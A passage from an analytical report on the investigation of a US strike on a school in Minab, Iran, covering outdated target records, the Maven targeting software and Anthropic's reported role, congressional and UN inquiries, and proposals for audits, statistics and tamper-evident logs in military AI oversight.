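A charge of dereliction of duty would be easier to prove. Under American military law, prosecutors would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and failed to carry it out, even if only through negligence. But it would be difficult to identify the right person to charge. The analyst in 2019 at least made a note. Later reviewers failed to correct the record, and planners and lawyers probably relied on that record.

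US Senator Kaine (2026) complained to Hegseth in July that the school had been on "the lists of verified targets". If the military did describe the target that way, people later in the targeting process had even less reason to check it. The officers most at risk of being charged would be any who read the warnings in the databases and disregarded them, because they would have done so deliberately.

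### Would an automatic check help?

The military has reportedly made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike. It has also added more checks against open sources and tightened the rules on refreshing old targets. Maven still can't correct the authoritative database.

That last limit could let the same failure happen again. Suppose an officer using Maven discovers that a barracks has become a clinic and records the change there. A planner who later takes the target from the official database will still see a barracks, just as planners did after the 2019 note.

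Letting Maven rewrite the database by itself would be risky, because a false correction would spread to everyone who uses it. It would be safer to send each contradiction to a named DIA analyst, who would have to accept or reject it by a deadline. Until then, the target would stay off the strike list.

Some targeting experts want software to automatically compare targets with services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person, The Decoder reports. This check would very probably have identified the school in Minab. It would be less likely to identify a recently opened clinic or a warehouse where families are sheltering, because these may not be marked on a map. An enemy could also add a false "school" label to a real barracks, so a mismatch should lead to a closer look rather than automatic removal from the target list.

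Whether such a check reduces errors of omission depends on what people stop doing once they have it. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains 20 that are mislabeled, and staff who review every target without software catch 10 of them. When software flags a mislabeled target, staff look harder, and they catch 90% of the mislabeled targets it flags.

| Arrangement | Wrong targets still on the list |
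|---|---|
| No automatic check; staff review every target | 10 |
| Check detects 80% of wrong labels; staff review only flagged targets | About 6 |
| Check detects 80%; staff also review the rest as before | About 4 |
| Check detects 40%; staff review only flagged targets | About 13 |
| Check detects 40%; staff also review the rest as before | About 7 |

Even a mediocre automated check helps if staff still review every target, but if they review only the targets it flags, it has to detect more than about 56% of the wrong labels to match staff working alone. Commanders who want faster targeting will be tempted to have only the flagged targets reviewed, and Bloomberg's account suggests that some staff at Central Command were already relying on Maven to catch wrong labels before it was able to.

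False alarms are another problem. If the better check also flags one correct target in ten, staff would receive 98 false flags and 16 real ones. At half an hour each, reviewing them all would take 57 hours of staff time. A team of ten with a week to spare could manage that, but on the eve of a war a commander might disregard the flags for the same reason that, according to CNN's sources, the databases' warnings were disregarded.

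The military could make this harder by requiring a commander who overrides a flag to record a reason. It could also have people fully check a random sample of unflagged targets, without telling them what the software found. If they found two wrong labels in a sample of 100, commanders could expect about 18 among the 886 targets the software had passed.

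## Who could find out what happened at Minab

Whether the changes to Maven will prevent another strike like the one at Minab depends on what went wrong there, and the only investigators known to have interviewed the staff involved work for the US military. According to O'Connor, their report was still unpublished on 26 November, almost nine months after the strike. Without it, Congress, journalists, UN investigators and researchers have established a lot about the missile, the building and the victims, but very little about the information in front of the officer who approved the strike.

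### The military's own inquiry

After a notable strike, the US military normally assesses the damage in three phases. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the missile hit the intended target. At Minab they took less than a week and indicated that the United States was responsible, according to Cohen's sources. In the third phase, analysts, usually from the DIA, go through all the satellite images and other intelligence to work out what happened. Nobody had ordered that review by early July.

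The military had meanwhile opened a separate investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command whom it has not named. Investigators planned to interview everyone from the planners and commanders to the people who carried out the strike, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). The general sent the findings to Central Command in April.

A US official told Cohen that this investigation was meant to replace the third phase, because the case needed someone independent of the agencies involved in the strike. That concern is reasonable, since the DIA had labelled the school as a military building and would have been reviewing its own mistake. But one of Cohen's sources replied that the agency's review would only have provided evidence, not decided who was at fault, and that both could have gone ahead at the same time.

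The same source suspected that Pentagon leaders wanted to avoid another embarrassment. In 2025 a third-phase DIA review had contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. The review leaked, and the agency's director later lost his job. An anonymous source's view of other people's motives is weak evidence, but that episode gave officials an obvious reason not to ask the DIA for another review.

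Central Command also let only a handful of officers see the interview findings, even though commanders were still launching strikes on Iran. If planners had told investigators that they expected Maven to flag old data, everyone else using Maven needed to know that quickly. The military has reportedly changed Maven since, so some of the lessons were evidently shared.

Officials' public statements became less definite as the inquiry went on. The table draws on Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026), Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026), and Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

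| Date in 2026 | What officials said or reportedly did |
|---|---|
| March | Trump says Iran hit the school; Hegseth announces an investigation |
| April | The investigating general submits findings to Central Command |
| 19 May | Admiral Cooper tells Congress that the investigation is "coming to an end" |
| 24 June | Trump says, "I don't think it was us" |
| 13 July | A Pentagon official says the investigation is "ongoing" |
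| 15 October | Bloomberg reports that Hegseth's advisers are holding the report until after the elections on 3 November |

Accounts of Cooper's testimony differ on how much he conceded. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, writes that Cooper said the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, describes a weaker link, to American strikes on nearby military sites. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the administration had still not directly accepted responsibility by September.

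Crust News, a small outlet hostile to the administration, is summarising an October Bloomberg story, which also said that the inquiry had been nearly finished for months. If that is right, the need to protect military secrets doesn't explain the delay before the elections, because the date of an American election doesn't affect what Iran could learn from the inquiry's report. But the elections can't fully explain the delay either, since the report was still unpublished more than three weeks after them. In June, NBC News had suggested that the Pentagon might classify the report and never release it (Reader Supported News' *Pentagon* reprints the story).

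Even a full report on Minab would cover only one strike. The Intercept (2026) reported that Cooper told senators in May there was one active investigation into civilian casualties from 13,629 munitions. If one munition in 1,000 had hit a mislabelled civilian building, there would have been about 14 such mistakes. An official quoted in the same article expected hundreds of cases from Iran and doubted that Central Command's remaining civilian harm staff could get through them.

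### What Congress asked for

Members of Congress started asking about the strike within days. GZERO Media reported that six Democratic senators wanted the Pentagon to explain how it had happened, and that a group of Democrats called for an investigation into whether the military had used Maven.

On 13 July, 25 senators wrote to Hegseth and Cooper asking for the complete, unredacted investigation, an unclassified version for the public, a plan to prevent similar mistakes, and a briefing, all within a week. Eleven days later, Kaine sent seven questions. He asked how analysts raise concerns about a target, what happens when they do, and why the school had stayed on the list. He also asked when the report would come out, where it was in the review process, who still had to sign it off, and what criteria they were using.

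Neither letter mentions Maven, although the U.S. Senate letter raises "technical safeguards" and the links between databases. The complete investigation would presumably cover the software. A senator who received only answers to Kaine's questions could learn how the 2019 note got lost and still not know what Maven displayed.

The secrecy argument is particularly weak against the request for an unredacted copy. Members of Congress can read classified documents in closed session, so Iran would not get the report unless somebody leaked it. Kaine's last four questions concern paperwork, and it is hard to see how the answers could help Iran.

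Democrats did not control the committees that could have issued subpoenas, so the senators had little power to insist and Hegseth could let both deadlines pass. The Senate's bipartisan draft defence bill would have restricted three-quarters of his travel budget until he handed over details of the strike, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls’ School Strike* (2026). But a draft has no legal force, and when WOKV reported on the bill, Congress still didn't have the report. Any committee that changes hands in January, after the Republicans' election defeats, will be able to demand it.

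Congress heard some public testimony, which outsiders could partly check. Cooper said the inquiry was "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base. Satellite images show that a wall had separated the school from the base for about a decade.

Official auditors examined the system around the strike. In May, the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had systematically failed to implement its policy on civilian harm, according to ScheerPost (2026). *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) describes GAO's October finding that the Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February, the month of the strike. These audits are useful evidence of neglect, and publishing them revealed no targets, but they don't establish whether more staff would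 have caught the mistake at Minab.

### What leaks can establish

Reuters reported on 5 March that military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible. Anonymous officials have since supplied almost everything the public knows about the target record.

Leaks can be wrong or incomplete even when the sources are honest. In March, one person told The Washington Post that the building had been identified as a factory and approved as a target. A second knew that an arms depot in the same area was on the target list, but did not know whether officials had mistaken the school for it. Later reports described a building labelled as part of a naval base. Each source may have seen only part of the file, or heard about it from someone else.

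As with the nuclear warnings, agreement between several news organisations is reassuring only if their sources are independent, and readers usually can't tell whether they are. Sources also choose what to leak, so an intelligence officer might emphasise the commanders who disregarded warnings, while someone from Central Command might emphasise the DIA's neglected record.

Still, without the leaks the public would have no account of the causes. The leaks also helped Congress ask better questions. The senators' July letter relies on press reports for its information about the 2019 note and the database warnings.

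### What the UN mission found

The UN Human Rights Council set up its fact-finding mission on Iran in 2022 to investigate human rights abuses there. In March, the UN's human rights chief urged Washington to finish its own inquiry into Minab (Arab News' *UN demands ‘justice’ after Iran school strike* (2026)). The mission wrote to the US government three times and received no reply, according to Shalev.

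In September the mission reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, both at Minab and at a sports complex in Lamerd. Central Command denies carrying out the Lamerd strike. The mission attributed at least 178 civilian deaths to the two attacks, including 22 at Lamerd. That leaves 156 for Minab, the same as the local prosecutor's count. Some coverage of the mission's report gives 157 for Minab, which matches Airwars' count.

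According to Anzalone, the mission found that the United States had "intentionally targeted" the school. The mission concluded that the missile hit the building it was aimed at, so the school was not hit by a stray missile or damaged by an attack on the base. It did not conclude that anyone knew the building was full of children. It based its case on recklessness, which roughly means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, and called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence".

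Recklessness is easier to show than a deliberate attack on a civilian building, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than the proof needed for a conviction. But recklessness still depends on what people knew. The mission's case against the approving commander is strong if that commander had read a warning that the intelligence was out of date, and much weaker if the warning never arrived, though others may still have been reckless. The mission had to infer what people knew from how recognisable the school was and how long the record had gone uncorrected.

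The unpublished inquiry might therefore help some of the officers involved. The State Department dismissed the mission's findings because the administration had withdrawn from the Human Rights Council, and the White House attacked the council's record. Neither response contained evidence about how staff had verified the target.

### What images, videos and names can answer

Researchers outside government worked from public material. The New York Times (2026) used satellite images, social media posts and videos to establish that a precision strike had severely damaged the school around the time of attacks on the base. It also verified a video of a Tomahawk hitting the base. According to ProPublica, the research group Bellingcat also authenticated a video, the day after Trump blamed Iran.

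Airwars spent months searching public sources for the names and ages of the dead. The Associated Press added interviews with researchers and civilians inside and outside Iran, but its reconstruction, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), still couldn't establish how many munitions hit the school or list all the victims. The AP blamed these gaps on both the Pentagon's silence and the Iranian government's use of the attack for political purposes.

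| Question | What outsiders established | What they still need |
|---|---|---|
| Whose missile was it? | Very probably American; no other country in the war is known to have fired Tomahawks | The launch records and the number of missiles |
| Was the school the aim point? | Very probably; the damage and the leaks both point to this | The coordinates in the strike order |
| Could staff have recognised it as a school? | Yes, from years of satellite images | Whether anyone looked at the newer images |
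| Who died? | Airwars confirmed at least 157 people | A complete list |
| Why was it on the target list? | Leaks describe an outdated label | The record and the history of changes to it |
| What did Maven display? | Leaks describe only what some staff expected | A saved display or a log |
| What did the approver read? | Almost nothing | The target file, the approval record and the time spent on it |

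Open sources are good at showing what happened on the ground, sometimes better than official statements. In July, Trump suggested without evidence that images of American missile fragments could be "AI generated". Anyone who doubts the images can compare them with footage from other sources, but they can't check an anonymous official's description of a database this way.

Satellite images can't show what was on an officer's screen. Staff could describe it, but their memories may be no more reliable than those of the pilots in the simulator. To find out, the military's investigators would need Maven to have saved what each user's screen showed, and there is no public confirmation that it does. If it doesn't, they can recover the record as it stood on 28 February, but not necessarily which parts of it appeared on the approver's screen.

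### What an AI supplier knows

The companies that supply the software may not know enough to fill this gap. Palantir built Maven, and Anthropic's Claude reportedly ran inside it during the war, but Anthropic seems to have known very little about how the military used its model.

Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing over the terms of use for Anthropic's model, Claude, when the war began. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. According to The Intercept, the argument followed a Wall Street Journal report that the military had used Claude in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars* (Angelo, 2026) describes how Trump told federal agencies and military contractors to stop doing business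 with Anthropic the day before the war, but the military reportedly used its AI in the Iran strikes anyway.

The public would have learned little about Minab under either side's terms. The strike involved no surveillance of Americans, and a person approved it, so Anthropic's two limits would not have applied. A limit on how a customer may use a model also doesn't require the customer to report how it used the model.

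On an ordinary commercial service, requests pass through the AI company's servers or a partner's, and the company may be able to examine them. On a classified network, the model runs on computers cut off from the internet, and the company's staff can see the requests and answers only if the government lets them. Without that permission, they don't know what an officer at Central Command asked the model on the first morning of a war, though they do know how it performed in their own tests and what they trained it to refuse.

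Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, The Next Web reported. His ignorance is plausible given how classified networks work, but it means that his assurance about the human decision could only have been based on general policy or what somebody had told him, not on first-hand knowledge of this strike.

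Palantir is probably closer to the evidence because it built the system that staff used. The company says nothing shows its software was at fault. That may be correct, but Palantir has a large contract to protect, and outsiders cannot check the claim without the logs.

The Pentagon's case against supplier vetoes is fairly strong. Elected leaders and the officers they appoint, not company executives, are legally responsible for military operations. If a supplier could refuse particular missions, a commander might lose a tool during a battle or have to follow different rules for each company's software. Congress and the courts can also change what is lawful, whereas voters have no say in a company's terms of service.

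Anthropic can reply that it asked for two fixed limits, agreed in advance, and that a customer who dislikes them can buy a different model. This answers the worry about losing a tool mid-battle better than the worry about who should set the rules. But none of the Pentagon's arguments justifies keeping suppliers uninformed. After a serious mistake, a supplier's engineers with security clearances could examine how their model performed without gaining any control over later strikes.

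The government has disclosed a supplier's role when doing so was useful. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the government acknowledged in June that it had used Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company, in strikes on Iran. It did so while supporting Musk's side in a federal lawsuit over a data centre. This makes it harder to argue that merely naming a model used in the campaign would endanger operations.

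In September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The move could make Minab harder to investigate. To repeat a request that staff made in February, investigators would need the same version of the model, the same instructions and the data as they stood that day. If the Pentagon didn't preserve these before replacing Claude, a later test could only show how a different system would have answered.

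### Kunduz and Kabul

The US military has published much more about earlier mistakes. On 3 October 2015, an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

| | Kunduz | Kabul | Minab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander publicly acknowledged a mistake | After 3 days | After 19 days | Not directly |
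| Military summarised the causes | After 53 days | After 66 days | Not by day 271 |
| Public could read the investigation | Redacted report after 209 days | Redacted parts after 16 months, through a lawsuit | Not by day 271 |

Central Command's Kunduz report ran to about 3,000 pages with its supporting documents. It explained that the crew had taken off early, without a full briefing or a no-strike list loaded in the aircraft. When their coordinates led to an empty field, they picked a nearby building that roughly matched the description of their target. They passed the hospital's location to their headquarters just before firing, but nobody there noticed that it was on the no-strike list. The military disciplined 16 people. Médecins Sans Frontières still wanted an independent inquiry, because the military had investigated itself.

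The Kunduz report describes what the crew saw, what headquarters knew and which checks failed. The same information is missing for Minab. Central Command published the Kunduz report while American forces were still fighting in Afghanistan. But Iran is a more capable opponent than the Taliban and could make better use of technical details, so a Minab report may need heavier redactions.

There is also a precedent for releasing data from a system still in use. In August 1988, about seven weeks after the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, the Pentagon published a redacted version of Fogarty's inquiry that included minute-by-minute data from Aegis. The Navy was still using Aegis, and Iran was the opponent in the area.

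The Kabul strike is a less encouraging example. The military at first said it had stopped an Islamic State attack. It acknowledged the mistake a week after a New York Times investigation identified the driver as an aid worker. The Air Force's inspector general then summarised the findings in public but kept the report classified. The newspaper sued and obtained parts of Central Command's investigation, which showed that analysts had reported possible civilian deaths within minutes of the strike, although the military had said that day that it had no indications of any.

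That detail embarrassed officials but was of little use to an enemy. A summary written by the organisation under investigation can leave out facts like this one, so it is no substitute for the underlying documents.

### What would releasing the Minab evidence give away?

| Withheld | Could it help Iran? | Could it embarrass officials? |
|---|---|---|
| A plain statement that an American missile hit the school | No; Iran controls the site | Yes, because Trump denied it |
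| The number of missiles | Very little | Slightly |
| The building's target record and the dates of past reviews | Somewhat, if it reveals how the US watched the base | Yes, especially the DIA |
| What Maven displayed | A full screenshot could; a description of the dates and warnings would help very little | Yes, including Palantir |
| Which AI models staff used, and for what | The names, hardly at all; detailed instructions and known weaknesses could | Yes, including the suppliers |
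| What the approver read, and for how long | Very little, once the intelligence sources are removed | Yes, probably more than anything else |
| The approver's name | Yes, by exposing that person to retaliation | Yes |
| How many other targets had outdated intelligence | The total, very little; a list, a great deal | Yes |
| The size of the civilian harm team | No | Yes |

The Pentagon has good reasons to withhold some of this, especially a list of targets with old intelligence, which could show Iran where American knowledge was poor. But often only part of a subject is sensitive. For example, a screenshot showing which sensors covered the base could be very useful to Iran, but the Pentagon could say whether the display gave the age of the intelligence while revealing very little that Iran could use. That would answer one of the main open questions about the strike.

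The time the approver spent reading is the hardest item to justify keeping secret on military grounds. Cooper has already boasted in public about how quickly American forces can approve a strike, which weakens any argument that releasing the figure would reveal that speed. Publishing it would support the military's account if the approver spent half an hour on the school, but officials would have an obvious reason to hide a time of 30 seconds.

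Fairness to the people involved is a better reason for some delay. Witnesses may speak more openly if their statements stay confidential, and publicity could prejudice a disciplinary case. The Kunduz report dealt with these concerns by removing most names, and it came out after the military had decided on discipline. The same approach would protect the Minab approver from retaliation while showing what that officer knew.

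Officials could also argue that admitting fault would give Iran propaganda, but Iran already uses the strike that way, and the leaks give it material. In September its state broadcaster carried PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026), which cites officials involved in the inquiry as saying that the United States knew within hours that it was responsible. PressTV is a poor source for that claim, but the Pentagon can't correct it with a published finding while it withholds its own account.

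## What can be disclosed without helping an adversary

Outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon is withholding its report on Minab to keep a satellite's capabilities secret or to shield an official from blame. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that AI adds its own opacity to government secrecy, and she calls the combination a "double black box".

### An opaque algorithm inside a secret institution

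Deeks discusses two black boxes in *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), an interview about her book of the same name. The outer box is the secrecy that has always surrounded national security work, and the inner box is an AI system whose reasoning people can't follow. *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025) notes that security agencies are racing to adopt such systems, mostly in classified settings.

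The secrecy of military programmes and the opacity of AI software each block the usual remedy for the other. When a bank's lending software is hard to understand, journalists, academics and rejected customers can test it from outside, but they can't test secret targeting software. When a military programme is secret, governments normally let a few people with security clearances question the officials who run it. But those officials may not know why the software ranked one building above another, so a senator could get honest answers and still learn little. Just Security's *The Double Black Box* adds that Congress has few staff for this work, and that growing executive power had weakened the checks on secret decisions well before AI arrived.

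Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, makes a similar point about planning. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*) that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise who check one another. Software may weigh the same factors, he said, but it is almost impossible to understand how it reached its answer.

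For many oversight questions, though, the inner box, meaning the opacity of the model itself, matters less than the metaphor suggests. An inspector can count a model's errors without knowing how it works, just as Skitka counted her students' errors without knowing how they reasoned. The missing evidence about Minab is mostly a target file, a display and an approval record, all of which a person could read. The inner box matters more for a system like Lavender, because if a man's family asks why he scored 85 out of 100, a list of the data that raised his score may not count as a reason.

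### How disclosure helps an enemy

An enemy who learns what a sensor can detect also learns what it misses, and can use that knowledge for as long as the sensor remains in service, which may be decades. A list of the conditions in which a model fails is valuable for the same reason, and retraining the model may not remove every weakness. The confidence level at which staff act reveals how much evidence a force needs before it strikes, and the force's response time reveals how long an enemy has to act.

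Overall performance figures can often be disclosed safely even when a breakdown by operating conditions would help an adversary. For example, a hypothetical system might be right 95% of the time in clear air and 60% of the time in dust. If six days in seven are clear and the other is dusty, it is right 90% of the time overall. Publishing the 90% would give an enemy almost no useful information, but publishing the two separate figures would reveal that the system is weak in dust.

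But an overseer needs those separate figures. If the force moves somewhere with dust on half the days, accuracy falls to 77.5%, and anyone relying on the published 90% will overestimate it. The public can safely have the overall figure, but someone with a clearance has to check whether it still applies.

A similar compromise is possible for thresholds. After Gaza, an overseer would want to know whether commanders lowered the required score when they ran short of targets. An inspector could report how many times they lowered it and who approved each change, without publishing the scores.

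Officials also worry that harmless facts can become revealing in combination. The date of a satellite image may mean little by itself, but the dates of 500 images could show which places the satellites seldom cover. This is a sound reason to withhold a full list, but officials can also use it to justify withholding almost anything, because no outsider can rule out every revealing combination.

The American executive order on classification forbids officials to classify information to conceal violations of law or prevent embarrassment. But the officials who apply that rule usually work in the same department as those who classified the information.

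### Who could see what

The risk of disclosing information depends on what it is, who receives it, and when. Armed forces would dispute some of the entries below, especially those on review times.

| Information | Oversight question it answers | What an adversary would gain | How soon the gain fades | Who could see it safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence and purpose of a system | Which decisions does software influence? | Little, unless it reveals an unknown sensor | Usually by the time thousands of people use the system | The public |
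| Test results | Did it work in conditions like those of this war? | The conditions in which it does badly | Only when developers fix the weakness | Cleared legislators and inspectors; the public could have a summary |
| Error rates | How often is it wrong, and how often do staff notice? | Little from an overall rate; a lot from rates for each condition | Within months for an overall rate | The public for the overall rate; inspectors and allied users for the details |
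| Review times | Could people realistically disagree? | Some idea of how fast the force responds | Once staffing or procedures change | Cleared legislators during a war; the public afterwards |
| Rules of engagement | How much civilian harm did commanders permit? | When the force will hold back | When commanders replace the rules | Cleared legislators and allies; the public for old limits |
| Decision logs | What did the approver see and do? | Sources, names and working methods | At different rates for different entries | An inspector, or a court in closed session |
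| Data sources | Was the evidence current and independent? | What sensors and informants can observe | After years; for informants, perhaps never | An inspector, and the ally who supplied the data; the public could know its age |
| Inquiry findings | What failed, and has anyone fixed it? | Any weakness that remains | Once the fix is in place | The public, after redaction |

Any disclosure carries some risk, because each additional reader might leak. If each cleared reader had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 3% with 30 readers and 41% with all 535 members of Congress. Sharing sensitive records with a small committee is therefore easier to defend than sharing them with every member.

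American law already requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in secret within 48 hours of certain lethal operations outside declared war zones. It would be hard to argue that the same committees can't safely learn, months later, how long officers spent approving a strike.

### What American law requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and last updated it in 2023. The directive requires senior officials to approve certain weapons before development and again before use, and it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive is public, so outsiders know the procedure, but it doesn't oblige the Pentagon to publish the reviews. It also doesn't cover software that only recommends targets, so Maven could have failed badly at Minab without violating the directive.

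The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees when it waives the directive for a weapon, and to describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Lawfare reports that the section also lets Congress see the department's legal analysis. These duties cover only exceptions to a weapons policy, so a committee would learn about a waiver for a drone but not about a decision to skip vetting.

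Another section of the act comes closer to covering decision support by requiring each intelligence agency to track the effectiveness, safety and lawfulness of its AI systems. This requirement applies to the Defense Intelligence Agency, which labelled the Minab school as military, but not to Central Command. An agency can also track its errors without disclosing them to anyone outside.

Committees in both chambers drafted broader rules for fiscal year 2027. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would give the Pentagon a year to revise its policies, including Directive 3000.09. The revised policies would cover AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on using force, including software for planning, target development and choosing weapons. They would have to address testing, training, overrides and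 the ability to audit a system.

The Pentagon would then report to the defence committees at least twice a year through 2032, listing the systems and uses it had reviewed and stating whether it had approved, restricted or suspended them. Clark called the extension to decision support a "big change".

The House draft does well on the first row of the table and poorly on most of the others. Committees would learn which systems exist and what reviewers decided about them, but the draft doesn't require them to be told error rates, review times or the share of targets that staff rejected. It leaves the defence secretary to decide what "auditability" means in practice. The timetable is also slow. If the act became law in December 2026, the new policy would be due almost two years after the first strikes on Iran.

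The Senate committee's draft is more specific about records. Its requirements include keeping the data and logic behind target selection and giving operators a way to intervene, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to judge whether systems work in realistic conditions, although that year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

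A repository of system failures could miss the Minab strike. If Maven displayed an old record as designed, and staff wrongly expected a warning, the software may not have technically failed. The definition of an incident would need to include wrong decisions people make while using a working system. The same question applies to the House draft's own programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

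Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former chief information officer of the Air Force, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI targeting "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum". He also warned that controls could make the military miss opportunities, and that Congress might be slow to loosen them as the software improves. The House draft partly addresses these concerns by not requiring the Pentagon to stop any current operation while it writes the new policy.

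These duties will be binding only if the final act contains them. The 8 December text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) still had to pass both chambers. One section, relevant to the second row of the table, covers the availability of the testing office's annual reports.

### Rules outside the United States

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law, but they don't have to publish the result. Lawyers disagree about whether the article covers decision-support software. It is hard to call a program that only stores maps a method of warfare, but one that selects which names an officer sees does shape how an army fights.

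States that review such software usually do so before using it. In Gaza, officers reportedly changed Lavender's threshold from day to day, so a review of the original version could have been out of date within a week. For a review to be useful, the reviewers would have to specify which changes require a new one.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers decision support. It calls for methods and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit, and for training that reduces automation bias. It also calls on governments to release "appropriate" information about how they carry it out, but each government decides what is appropriate. The declaration isn't legally binding, and although dozens of governments have endorsed it, China and Russia have not.

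The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A general language model still falls under the act as a civilian product, so regulators may learn about its known weaknesses, but the act gives them no power to ask how an army used it to rank targets.

Britain discloses much more about its procedures than about their results. In 2024 the Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its rules for dependable AI. The rules apply across defence, including decision support, and make senior officers responsible for implementing them. The public can find out who is supposed to accept a risk, but the ministry does not publish what the tests found. It has acknowledged only one civilian death from its years of air strikes against Islamic State, a figure that outside researchers find implausible.

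The Netherlands gives an independent body more access. Its review committee for the intelligence services can look directly into their systems, and it publishes reports with the secret parts removed. In 2016 it reported on how Dutch military intelligence contributed to targeting, so public oversight of this subject is possible.

But that report didn't disclose a Dutch air strike on a bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, which had killed at least 70 civilians the year before. The Dutch government publicly acknowledged its role only in 2019, after journalists had revealed it. A later commission found that the Dutch had relied too heavily on American intelligence. Allies who fly the aircraft therefore need to see data sources and error rates as well as target lists, so that they can meaningfully check the targets themselves.

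The United Nations held three days of talks on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, the first UN gathering of its kind, Klare reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). Individual states and organisations had started the earlier discussions outside any formal UN process, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

India told the meeting that responsibility for using force "cannot be transferred to machines", NDTV reported. Privacy International's *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argued that human rights law already binds states throughout a system's life, in war as well as peace. Neither position specifies which records a ministry should keep or who may read them. The talks were informal and created no duty to disclose anything. *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), an analysis from the Geneva policy centre GCSP,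 says they could be a first step towards a permanent forum, but that the great powers' reluctance would probably make that difficult.

### Auditors, statistics, logs and delays

Cleared technical auditors would address both of Deeks's boxes, because they could enter the secret institution and test the software. They could give a system old cases whose answers are now known, count its mistakes, and check how many the staff had caught. The British judges who supervise surveillance powers already have a panel of technical advisers.

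Audits let more people learn a system's weaknesses and take up the time of busy staff, so commanders may object to them. But auditors could work on a copy of the system, with saved data, after the busiest days of a campaign. They would also need the right to see the supplier's records. In *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*, Arguello advises governments to settle questions about auditing and incidents before they sign a military AI contract. Otherwise, a government that buys foreign software may be unable to investigate its own strikes.

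The military could publish aggregate statistics on review times and rejected targets, which would help settle the argument over Maven's speed. The statistics could go in the annual report on civilian casualties that American law already requires.

Disclosing the average review time would not be enough, because an average can hide rushed reviews. If staff spend one minute on each of 900 targets and 271 minutes on each of another 100, the average is 28 minutes, although they hurried through nine targets in ten. A better statistic is the share of targets reviewed for less than a set time, such as two minutes. The Pentagon would also have to combine data from enough strikes to conceal the details of individual ones, since an average based on one strike reveals that strike's exact review time.

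The military would probably object that rejection rates, like approval rates, are a poor measure of how carefully staff work. To address this, inspectors could plant some wrong targets in exercises and report what share the staff caught. An enemy would gain little from learning that a whole command caught 85% of them.

Protected logs would help investigators most. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in a memo published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), want the Pentagon to require logs, and the Senate draft would require records of target selection. Investigators would still need proof that nobody altered a log after a disaster. A computer can turn each day's log into a short digital fingerprint, which the military could give to an inspector that evening. If the log includes a long random number, nobody can recover its contents from the fingerprint. If someone later changes even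 one time stamp, the log's fingerprint will no longer match the one the inspector holds.

This method can't show that an entry was true when somebody wrote it, or that nothing was left out. Software should therefore automatically record what the display showed and what the reviewer did. Officers may still object that a permanent record will make people afraid to express doubts, and that a stolen archive would help an enemy. Keeping private discussions out of the automatic log would ease the fear of speaking openly, and encrypting the archive and storing it away from the front would reduce the risk from theft.

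For most strikes, an inspector or a committee is more likely than a court to read the log. American judges have generally left targeting decisions to the executive. In 2010, for example, an American appeals court refused to hear a case from the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory that American missiles had destroyed in 1998.

Delayed release suits inquiry findings and old rules of engagement. American classified records can normally stay secret for 25 years, and some stay secret longer. A much shorter deadline after a strike that killed civilians would make officials justify each passage they still wanted to withhold. The Vincennes and Kunduz reports came out within seven months of the attacks, while the wars were still being fought, so a one-year deadline doesn't seem reckless.

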